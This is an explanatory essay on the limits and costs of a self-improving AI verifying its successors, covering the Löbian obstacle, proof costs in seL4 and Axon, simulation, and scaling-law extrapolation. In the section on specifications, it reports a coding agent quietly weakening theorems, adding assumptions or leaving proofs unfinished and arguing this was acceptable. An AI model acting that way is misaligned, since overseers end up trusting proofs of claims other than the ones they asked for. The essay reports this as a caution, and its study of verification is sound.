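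The machine could approve a successor that used weaker axioms. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ consist of $T_k$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. A machine using $T_{10}$ can trust the proofs of a successor using $T_9$, which can trust a successor using $T_8$. After ten changes, the machine uses $T_0$ and cannot approve another successor that reasons with ordinary arithmetic. A chain of successors approved by proof therefore needs successively weaker theories, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes.

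This may matter less in practice. The obstacle doesn't arise when the successor is just a sorting routine, since the incumbent can prove things about the routine without relying on any proofs it produces. Where it does arise, the designer could start with a million levels, and most of the theorems an engineer needs would probably be provable at the bottom level. But the designer then sets the number of generations at the start, and the chain can't extend it.

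The post introducing the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argues for proof because risk accumulates over repeated changes. If each change has an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, a system has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand changes. Proofs from true axioms do not add a new risk each time, and the inside of a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about it to make sense. The argument is weaker for the world outside the chip. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that proofs about that world would rest on assumed probabilities and be no more reliable than statistical calculations.

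Some readers of the post doubted that the model was relevant. One commenter thought AI could be designed in so many ways that work on this one design was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied, roughly, that you have to start somewhere, and that an exact account of one design at least lets people state what it fails to do. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives little reason to expect that real systems will run into the obstacle.

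### Repairs to the Löbian obstacle

The simplest repair is to let the machine act on a proof that $A_0$ is *provable*, as well as on a proof of $A_0$ itself. This works for the assistant, but Weaver points out that it leaves gaps. The machine might prove that $A(n)$ is provable for each number $n$, but be unable to prove that $A(n)$ holds for all $n$. Or it might prove "either $A_0$ is true or $A_0$ is provable" but be unable to prove either half.

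Weaver's own proposal calls a sentence *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In his system, every true sentence is assertible, but the system may not infer that a sentence is true because it is assertible. The system can then prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also shows that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. The designer would have to let the machine act on assertible sentences, and the machine could not prove that this is safe. The system also does not assume that sentences about assertibility are either true or false.

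Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that too much trust causes a different problem. A machine might have to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. If it trusts its successor's proofs completely, it can reason that the successor will either press the button or make sure that a later version does, so it doesn't need to press the button now. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox.

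One partial solution, *parametric polymorphism*, puts an unspecified number $\kappa$ in the axioms in place of a fixed level. When a successor proves a claim involving $\kappa$, the incumbent may conclude the same claim with $\kappa-1$. All generations can then use the same axioms. The incumbent's conclusion is slightly weaker than the successor's, so the designer has to state the goal in a form where this loss does no harm.

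*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem beyond proof-based machines. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. The paper proposes two replacements. Löb's theorem follows from a few basic rules, such as that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. A logic that allows self-reference and avoids the theorem therefore has to weaken at least one of these rules.

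Another approach is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches such results for agents that maximize expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its information.

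With probabilistic trust, risk again accumulates over successive changes, though this may be manageable. If the risk is 0.1 percent for the first change and halves with each later one, the total stays below 0.2 percent however many changes there are. Limiting the risk this way is possible, but it takes more work because each check has to be stricter than the last.

### No fastest program

So far the limits have concerned what a successor does and whether its reasoning can be trusted. Efficiency has a limit of its own, which Manuel Blum proved in 1967. Choose any degree of speed-up, for example an exponential one. Blum's speed-up theorem guarantees that there is some function for which every program has a much faster rival: if the first takes $t_1(x)$ steps on input $x$, the rival's time $t_2(x)$ satisfies

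$$2^{t_2(x)}\leq t_1(x)$$

for all but finitely many inputs. If the first program takes $2^{1000}$ steps on one of these inputs, the rival takes at most 1,000. The rival has a faster rival too, and so on forever. For such a function there is no "most efficient" successor, and so nothing for a check to certify as the best.

This is less dramatic in practice. Any function with this exponential speed-up must be hopelessly slow to compute on large inputs, because its running time has to stay positive however many times it is reduced this way. The running time on any single input also can't keep shrinking forever, so the list of exceptions has to grow as the chain of rivals gets longer. A system with a limited life handles only finitely many inputs, and some program is the fastest for those, even if nobody can find it. The theorem also gives no general way to find the faster rival.

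Sorting is close to the opposite case. Any method that sorts a million records by comparing them needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. The merging routine needs about 20 million, so a successor could save less than a tenth of them. For an ordinary task like this one, the possible savings are much more likely to run out than to continue through an endless series of better programs.

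### When the designer supplies the proof

A common reply to these results is that they concern arbitrary programs, while a designer builds one specific program and can write a proof along with it. Kruel's critic made this argument in 2010.

The reply largely answers Rice's theorem and Theorem 1. A system that considers only candidates with proofs can reject the rest without classifying them. If the self-referring candidate $q$ arrives without a proof, the system rejects it and $q$ then outputs 1, so the system has technically missed an improvement. This seems a minor loss. Missing useful changes found by trial and error is more serious, because there may be no reasoning behind them to turn into a proof.

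The reply doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, where the incumbent is already the designer and can choose any successor it likes. The incumbent still has to reason about proofs the successor hasn't found yet. It could ask the successor to send back every proof for checking, but then it would have to keep running and couldn't fully hand over control. Alternatively, the human designers could install a small proof checker that every generation must use and none may change. Trust in the checker would then rest on the designers' own reasons for believing its axioms, but the system could no longer improve that part of itself.

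Writing a proof alongside the program does not prevent the loss in the ten-task example either, because each update could come with a correct proof that it raises the bounded score. Despite Blum's theorem, a designer may be able to prove that a successor is faster than the incumbent, and a system deciding whether to switch doesn't need to know that nothing faster exists.

### The claim that only unchanging systems can be certified

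Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that a system can be certified to stay safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

His central theorem concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the rule depends only on what the program computes, that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program which never gives any output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe. It then follows from Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status.

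The corollary's conclusion doesn't follow from its premise. It starts from a system already known to be safe and concludes that no procedure can decide whether the next version will be safe. But in the paper's own example, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the rule produces a version that answers at most on input 0. Every safe system becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The only hard question is whether the present system is safe, which the corollary takes as known.

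For some rules of self-modification, there is no general way to predict whether the next version of a program will be safe. Suppose that "safe" means outputting 0 on input 0, and that the next version, given input 0, first runs the old version on input 1 and then outputs 0. The next version is safe only if the old version halts on input 1, and no procedure can decide that for every safe program.

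But a careful system can avoid such rules. If every rewrite left the response to input 0 alone and changed only the others, the system could keep changing forever and the proof of its safety would take one line. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem's scope, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. The size of that loss matters, but the theorem gives no way to measure it.

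He also argues that having one AI supervise another only moves the problem up a level, because each supervisor would need its own supervisor. His proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself by a rule that can make it unsafe. A fixed proof checker doesn't modify itself, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

His results about practical checking assume a verifier that sees a program's outputs on finitely many inputs. Such a verifier can pass a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on the rest, which is a real weakness of testing. But he is wrong to claim that every verifier that finishes must work this way. A proof checker can use a short algebraic proof to confirm that a program which doubles whole numbers gives an even result for every one of infinitely many inputs, without running the program.

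His simplest point, about time, holds despite these objections. If a system starts running its successor before the check has finished, the successor acts unverified until then. The system can avoid this by waiting, but it gets no benefit from the new version while it waits.

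## The cost of finding and checking proofs

A fully formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker goes through the list once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. This is why Kruel's critic could call checking a supplied proof almost trivial.

People rarely write out every step of a proof. They use a *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle or Lean, which accepts a script containing commands like "simplify this" and fills in the missing steps. Checking a script therefore involves some searching, so even a short script can take a long time.

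### Why finding a proof takes longer

A computer can check a proof of at most $n$ symbols in a time that grows as a modest power of $n$, such as $n^2$. Deciding whether a statement has such a proof is therefore in *NP*, the class of problems whose solutions are this easy to check. It is also *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

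NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't determine how hard a particular proof is to find. A designer who writes programs with proof in mind may never meet the worst case, so the computation needed to find a proof could vary very widely.

The search also assumes that $n$ is manageable. By Gödel's speed-up theorem (announced in 1936), some statements have only enormous proofs in one formal system but short ones in a stronger system. Take a consistent system $S$ that includes arithmetic, and a sentence that amounts to "$S$ has no proof of this sentence shorter than $10^{100}$ symbols". If $S$ had such a proof, $S$ could also prove that the proof exists, which would contradict the sentence and make $S$ inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true. $S$ can prove it by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof, but every proof of it in $S$ has at least $10^{100}$ symbols.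 With the extra axiom that $S$ is consistent, the argument above that the sentence is true becomes a fairly short proof.

A system that keeps its original axioms may lack the computing resources for a long proof that one more axiom would make easy. But it would need some reason to trust the new axiom, and it can't prove its own consistency. Logicians constructed their examples specifically to show this effect, and there is little evidence that ordinary claims about software need such long proofs.

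### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1996 to take advantage of the fact that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. The user of a program publishes a safety policy, for example that the program never reads memory outside a certain region. The producer supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's machine works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, and a small trusted checker confirms that it does. The user doesn't have to trust the producer, because if someone tampers with the program, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

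When an outside designer finds the proof and supplies it with the successor, the incumbent saves computation because it only has to check the proof. But if the incumbent designs its own successor with fixed resources, it must use the same processor to find and check the proof. It then saves computation only to the extent that knowing why the design works makes the proof easier to find.

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. Its optimizer has not been proved correct, but each time it rewrites a program, it also produces a certificate, a list of facts relating the old version to the new one. A checker that has been proved correct then accepts or discards the rewrite. The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof.

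That proof lets the optimizer change many times without further proofs. The coding agent that wrote Axon proposed a new rule for deciding which variables to keep in the processor's registers, and the rule made some programs up to 1.85 times faster. Writing the rule took several minutes and required no changes to the proofs. Together, Axon's optimizations speed up a standard set of benchmark programs by a geometric mean of more than five times, according to *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026).

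But checking was not always easy. At first, one kind of certificate took so long to check that the process was practically unresponsive. The agent fixed this by replacing a slow data structure. The checker also rejected some correct rewrites because it couldn't handle the comparisons they used, and extending it meant repairing the checker's own proofs.

### What seL4 cost

The most detailed record of the work a large proof takes comes from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor, so an error there can affect every other program. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, report that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, of which the proof covers 7,500. The proof, including its libraries and automatically generated parts, is 200,000 lines of Isabelle script, or about 27 for each line of code it covers. The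 part of Isabelle that checks proofs is small, and they say that an independent checker would need only a few hundred lines.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) gives a fuller account of the work on the seL4 kernel. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of those 20.5 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and about 11 went into the proof specific to seL4. The whole project cost $362 per line of code. The team expected a similar new kernel to need only six person-years of proof, which would lower the cost to $127 per line.

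The seL4 proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after testing and early use had found 16. The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009.

A self-improving system would have to pay for re-proving after every change, and the team recorded several examples:

| Change | Work to make it | Work to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
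| New system call combining existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not reported; under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The reply permissions were a small change in code, but they broke several *invariants*, which are properties that must hold at all times, such as "every thread in the ready queue can run". Establishing invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so doubling both the operations and the invariants quadruples the number of combinations to consider, though many will be trivial.

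This gives some support to the premise that more advanced successors are harder to verify, but the effort seems to depend on how much the parts of a program interact, rather than on what the program can do. Earlier proofs can also make later ones take much less work. The team needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that the kernel enforces limits on who may change data, because they could work with the simpler specification instead of the C code. They estimated that working directly on the code would have taken about ten times as long.

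The team also left some improvements unverified. The kernel's fastest route for passing messages took 227 processor cycles in its verified version and 188 in the best unverified one. Nothing fundamental prevented the team from verifying the faster version, but redoing the proof for each small gain was not always worth the work. A careful self-improving system could likewise have faster code that it can't yet justify using.

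### Proofs written by AI systems

Verifying seL4 took mostly human labour, and AI systems can now do much of that kind of work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* measured the effort in person-years, while recent projects report days. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler from one author's experiment with Anthropic's Claude Code. The proof took about 96 hours, while a comparable one had taken the same author several months by hand.

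Lean (2026) reports a larger project by Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore. With Claude's help, he wrote a 39,000-line proof about the part of the Move programming language that controls how programs share data. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

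Axon took 34 days. Of its 38,188 lines of Lean, 30,997 are theorems and their proofs, and Claude Code wrote all of them under Rinard's supervision. The agent spent nearly all its running time searching for proofs, while writing and testing the compiler took negligible time. At least in this project, proving a program correct took a machine much longer than writing it, as it does for people.

The largest example is Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, in which dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). People occasionally told the agents what to do next. They also supplied a platform for organizing the work, because the agents had lost track of the project in their first attempts. Anthropic gives no price. At an assumed $25 per million output tokens, the output would cost about $150,000,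 and the text the agents read would add to that.

The agents were following a simplified version of a proof that mathematicians had known since the 1990s, so the project shows more about how much work it takes to write out a proof than how much it takes to discover one. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalize the theorem, made a similar point in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, saying that we learned nothing about mathematics from the result.

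*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects prices for several other systems. One agent averages $68 a problem on a set of university competition problems, and another averages $975 on research-level mathematics. AxProverBase averages $12.60 but solves only 54 percent of the competition set.

They also estimate that verifying seL4 at that cheapest price would cost $0.9 million for the roughly 70,000 statements to be proved, or $1.8 million for the roughly 140,000 that include those that changed over the years. By the seL4 team's figures, the 11 person-years of proof specific to the kernel cost roughly $1.5 million. On this estimate, AI would make the proof much faster to produce but not clearly cheaper.

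The estimate is rough because the price comes from other benchmarks, and kernel proofs may be easier or harder than those. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested language models on a representative seL4 theorem, and their proofs still failed after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

Prices are also falling quickly. Xu and colleagues' own agent edits a proof as a tree of goals instead of a text file, so it makes fewer requests to the language model. On problems that both could solve, it cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than an agent from Amazon. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of up to 30.9 percent over the strongest competing system, and its own system solved every problem on two of five benchmarks.

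### The specification

Rinard's agent did not always prove what he had asked for. When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem, added an assumption, or left part of the proof unfinished and argued that this was acceptable. Lean flags unfinished parts, but it accepts a correct proof of a weaker theorem. Someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one.

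Someone also has to check the definitions a proof relies on. Axon's proofs depend on about 200 lines that define the source language and 500 that describe the processor. Rinard looked over these lines and found them plausible, but did not audit them rigorously.

The specifications omitted at least one requirement. Apple's macOS reserves a particular processor register, and Axon was using it to store ordinary values. An ordinary test found the mistake. A correctness proof could easily have missed it, because the processor description covered the hardware but not the operating system's rules.

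Writing a specification doesn't have to take much labour. The abstract specification of the seL4 kernel took four person-months, about 2 percent of the time spent on the correctness proof. Although the engineers already knew fairly well what a kernel should do, the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in that specification. About half the changes at that stage related to errors in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof more convenient.

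A proof is much less likely to reveal a requirement that is missing from the specification. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala gives an example in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. An email server might return the right messages to each employee, as specified, but take slightly longer when the boss has received certain mail. An employee could learn something about the boss's mail from the delay. To prevent this, the designer has to remember to cover timing in the specification, as well as other indirect signals, such as when the server writes to memory.

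With proof-carrying code, whoever sets the policy still has to do this work. In a self-improving system, that is the incumbent or its human designers, however good the successor's producer is at proving things. If the successor is meant to keep the incumbent's goals, the work includes formalizing them.

### When the old program is the specification

The specification takes much less work to write when the successor only has to do what the old program did. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 formal statements from a textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct. A tool generated the specifications, because each translation only had to match the original. The models completed 97 percent of the work on their own. People spent about two person-days on six very difficult statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole task would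 have taken people about 2.75 person-years.

Chlipala describes a case in which even the proof needs to be found only once. Suppose a compiler comes with a proof that its output always behaves the same as its input. When the compiler compiles its own source code, the theorem applies to the new version too, and to every later version produced the same way. The work of finding the original proof is spread over as many generations as the system runs. The CakeML compiler already does verified self-compilation.

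The gains from this process are limited, though, because the output normally stops changing after a couple of rounds if the source code stays the same and the compiler is deterministic. Further improvement needs new optimizations, which Chlipala hopes a compiler could find by searching through many alternative programs. Each would still have to come with a proof or pass a verified checker, as in Axon.

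### Why trained networks are harder

Training adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters to improve its outputs. Nobody chooses most of these parameters for an explicit purpose, so there are no reasons behind them for a designer to turn into a proof. The network is still a precise mathematical function, so one can try to prove things about it directly.

Many neural networks are made of *ReLU* units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. These properties have the form "if the inputs lie in this range, the outputs lie in that range", and verifying one means deciding whether any input violates it.

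The reason is that ReLU units can represent logic. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$$

is 0 when $c=1$ and $a=b=0$, and 1 otherwise. It therefore gives the truth value of "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". A network can combine many such clauses, with extra units to force the inputs to be 0 or 1. Asking whether its output can reach a certain value is then the same as asking whether all the clauses can be true together, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

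Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyze. But 300 units have $2^{300}\approx 2\times10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive. Verifiers avoid checking every combination by calculating bounds on each unit's value, which can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. When the bounds are too loose, verifiers split the problem into cases.

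Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks of 300 units each, designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property they checked was that the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took hours. Newer verifiers handle much larger networks, and the field's annual competition has included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But there the verifier only has to prove that the classification of one particular image doesn't change when the pixels change very slightly. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and people want to know far more about them.

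An incumbent that runs on a neural network can still prove some improvements. It might rewrite the routine that multiplies the network's matrices and prove that the new routine gives the same results as the old one, which serves as the specification. This takes some care because computers round their results, and reordering the operations can change the rounding. Axon's definitions, for example, treat a combined multiply-and-add instruction as rounding twice, but the processor rounds once.

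A proof that a newly trained model always gives the same answers as the old one would show that it had not become more capable. To prove that the new model was more capable, the old one would need a formal definition of a better answer. Such definitions exist for sorting or chess, but not for most of the work people want AI systems to do. The old model could prove that the new one scored higher on a fixed list of tasks, but that proof would be little more than a record of running the tests.

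## The cost of simulating a successor

A system that can't prove what its successor will do might run the successor inside itself and observe the results. One reply to Kruel in 2010 was that an intelligence can simulate itself, at reduced speed and perhaps with extra memory, if it has enough computing power. The amount of computation needed varies enormously with the kind of simulation. Simulating an exact copy on one input takes little more computation than the run itself, but testing every possible input is usually infeasible. A smaller copy can take little computation to run, but it may behave differently.

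### An exact copy on one input

Turing showed in 1936 that a single *universal machine* can imitate any other machine, given a description of it. At each step, the universal machine looks up what the other machine would do next and does it. In 1966, F. C. Hennie and Richard Stearns showed how to imitate $N$ steps in at most $CN\log N$ steps, where $C$ depends on the imitated machine but not on the length of its input. For a trillion steps, $\log_2 N$ is about 40. The memory needed grows only by a constant factor.

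A real computer can usually run a successor directly instead of imitating its instructions one by one. If the successor uses the same instructions as the incumbent's processor, the incumbent can start it as an ordinary program and interrupt it after a set number of steps. Imitation is necessary only when the successor needs different hardware, and the size of that hardware may then add more time than the imitation does. If the successor would keep a thousand processors busy and the incumbent has one of the same kind, simulating a day of the successor's work takes at least a thousand days.

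A slow simulation of a successor can still be faster than the incumbent. Even if simulation makes each comparison a hundred times slower, the merging routine sorts a million records about 250 times faster than the crude one.

Memory can be a harder limit. The incumbent has to hold its own program, the successor's program and the successor's working data, so an incumbent with fixed memory has no room for a successor that would fill all of it. But Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that simulating $t$ steps needs only about $\sqrt{t\log t}$ cells of memory, however much the original program used. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion steps would need about 6.3 million cells, compared with 25 billion under the best earlier bound.

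The method divides the run into blocks and recomputes a block's results whenever a later block needs them, instead of storing them all. A block may run many times, so saving memory this way can take an enormous amount of extra time. Williams proved the result for multitape Turing machines, a standard theoretical model. He doesn't know how to extend it to computers that can jump to any memory address, except when the order of reads and writes is easy to work out in advance.

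A simulation may also have to include the incumbent. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) discusses a computer that simulates the entire universe, itself included. The simulated computer would also have to run the simulation, and so would the computer inside that one, without end. The real computer also could not predict events before they happened, because it would predict its own state wrongly. A successor is far smaller than the universe, and simulating it needn't include the incumbent unless the two will run side by side, in which case the same problem arises. A milder version arises if the successor would begin by simulating a successor of its own. If each level of simulation halves the speed, the tenth level runs about a thousand times slower.

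### Why there is no general shortcut

The *time hierarchy theorem* limits an incumbent's ability to learn the result of a long run without going through all the steps. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the theorem in 1965, and Hennie and Stearns sharpened it a year later. For any time limit $f(n)$ that a machine can count out for itself, where $n$ is the length of the input, there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in time proportional to $f(n)\log f(n)$, but that no program solves in time that grows more slowly than $f(n)$.

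The proof uses the same trick as the candidate that defeats its own check. Suppose a predictor could determine, for every program, whether it outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and could always do so in at most $T/100$ steps. A program that ran the predictor on itself and did the opposite of what it predicted would finish in little more than $T/100$ steps, well within the limit, so the prediction would be wrong. Therefore no such predictor exists.

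A predictor that runs each program for $T$ steps avoids the contradiction because the self-referring program times out, as it does under a bounded score. No method that works for every program can be much faster than this.

Particular programs can still have shortcuts. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one at a time, takes about a trillion steps, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same total in three operations. A well-designed successor has few shortcuts to its full output, because any much faster way for the incumbent to predict that output would itself be a better successor. There may still be a quick way to establish a single property, such as that the successor's answers are always even.

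### Every possible input

One run shows what the successor does with one input. An input of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so if each run takes $T$ steps, running the successor on all of them takes $2^n\times T$ steps. Testing every 40-bit input, the length of five characters of plain text, takes about $1.1\times10^{12}$ runs. The times below assume runs of 1,000 steps on a processor that performs a billion steps a second.

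| Length of input | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $1.0\times10^{6}$ | 1 second |
| 32 bits | $4.3\times10^{9}$ | 72 minutes |
| 40 bits | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 13 days |
| 64 bits | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | 585,000 years |

Each extra bit doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times as fast gets through only about ten more bits.

The guarantees that Moser and colleagues recover for bounded scores depend on exhaustive runs of this kind. Their searcher may have to run each of $B$ proposals for $T$ steps on every input the score covers. If the score covers all $n$-bit inputs, that takes about $B\times2^n\times T$ steps. A thousand proposals would increase the time for 40-bit inputs from 13 days to 35 years.

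They extend the guarantee to successors that interact with an environment, provided that there are finitely many possible actions and observations and that the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A successor that gets one yes-or-no answer at each of 40 steps could receive any of $2^{40}$ sequences, as many as there are 40-bit inputs.

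### Abstraction and symmetry

An incumbent can often skip most inputs because many of them are equivalent. Suppose the successor controls ten identical pumps, each of which is off, starting, running or broken. That gives $4^{10}$ combinations, or just over a million. If the successor treats all the pumps alike, only the number of pumps in each state matters, which leaves 286 cases.

*Abstraction* drops detail that the question doesn't depend on. The sign of the product of two 64-bit numbers depends only on whether each is negative, zero or positive, so nine cases can replace about $3.4\times10^{38}$ pairs. The same abstraction fails for addition, because a positive and a negative number can have a sum of either sign. It can even fail for multiplication, because on many computers a product too large for 64 bits wraps round and may have the wrong sign, which the nine cases would not reveal.

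Some sorting routines compare and swap records in a fixed sequence of positions, whatever the data. If such a routine correctly sorts every list of twenty 0s and 1s, it also correctly sorts every list of twenty 64-bit numbers. About a million runs are therefore enough to establish that it sorts all $2^{1280}$ of those lists. This shortcut doesn't apply to the merging routine, which chooses each comparison based on the results of earlier ones.

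In all these examples, somebody first has to establish that the skipped inputs are equivalent to the tested ones, perhaps by proving from the code that the successor never uses a pump's number. The incumbent then replaces a huge number of runs with a few runs and a small proof. So a simulation takes little computation only if the simplification preserves the property of interest, and showing that it does takes some work.

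### Training a smaller copy

AI laboratories simplify in a different way. Training a full-sized model for every new idea would take far too much computation, so they train small models and extrapolate. The usual tool is a *scaling law*, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of training text, and $\epsilon$ is the loss that would remain however large $p$ and $d$ became. A laboratory trains several small models, fits the five constants to their losses, and then uses the $p$ and $d$ of the large model to predict its loss. If the laboratory always divides its computation $c$ optimally between $p$ and $d$, the loss above $\epsilon$ falls as a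 power of $c$.

The forecast is sensitive to the exponent of that power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which means that halving the loss above $\epsilon$ takes about 1,700 times as much computation. They quote a well-known earlier estimate of 0.154, which implies only 90 times as much. The earlier study used different data and divided text into tokens differently, so both figures may be right, but a laboratory that used the wrong exponent would get a forecast that was far off.

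OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used much smaller training runs to forecast GPT-4's loss and its success on some programming problems. Those forecasts were for one recipe given more computation. An incumbent that uses small runs to choose between two designs also needs the design that performs better at small scale to perform better at full scale.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that a laboratory that can extrapolate from runs with a thousandth of the computation can do a thousand trials with the computation of one full-scale run. They add in a footnote that algorithms that are good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, so results from small runs may not carry over.

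Small models also need a lot of tuning. Before training, researchers choose *hyperparameters*, such as how far each update moves the parameters. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four or 16 combinations at each model size, they could not fit a usable scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. If every design needed 256 runs, the thousand small-model trials would cover about four designs.

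Tuning gets easier as models grow. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A random search would therefore need about 37 tries at the smaller size and ten at the larger for a 95 percent chance of finding a good setting. The smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor, so a thorough search is practical. But Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

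### Which improvements survive enlargement

Some gains in training speed shrink as models grow. An *optimizer* is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training, and the standard one for language models has long been AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, many of which were claimed to be twice as fast. Much of the claimed speed-up came from poor tuning of AdamW, since changing a single setting in a widely used recipe could double AdamW's speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

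If the advantage kept falling by the same amount for each tenfold increase in size, it would disappear just below three billion parameters. But it may not fall that steadily, and the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a variant of one of these optimizers. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, so an incumbent can't safely stop the trials early to save computation.

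Other gains grow with scale. Before 2017, many language models were *LSTMs*, networks that process text one word at a time, and most developers have since switched to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the computation laboratories used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Someone who tested only the smallest models would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scales.

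Small models were a worse guide to dividing computation between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers concluded from experiments on small models that parameters should grow much faster than text, but a 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. The two rules work about equally well within the range of the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer rule made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of computation, assuming that developers had been following the old one.

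Most of the smaller changes tested, such as different ways of encoding word order, gave about the same gain at every model size. These gains are the easiest to verify on a small copy, though testing each change separately can exaggerate the total. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

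Lourie and colleagues also report a success for small experiments. Using small, well-tuned models, they found that placing a Transformer's normalization layers before each block works better as models grow. These layers keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, and researchers once took years to settle where to put them.

It is less certain how common these scale effects are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a model to past results and found that changes in the scaling exponents had contributed negligibly to progress. Gundlach and colleagues support their view with direct experiments, but their models had at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models are also extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the claim that progress has mostly favoured large scales as conclusively shown, which seems too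 strong if the evidence depends on extrapolations like these.

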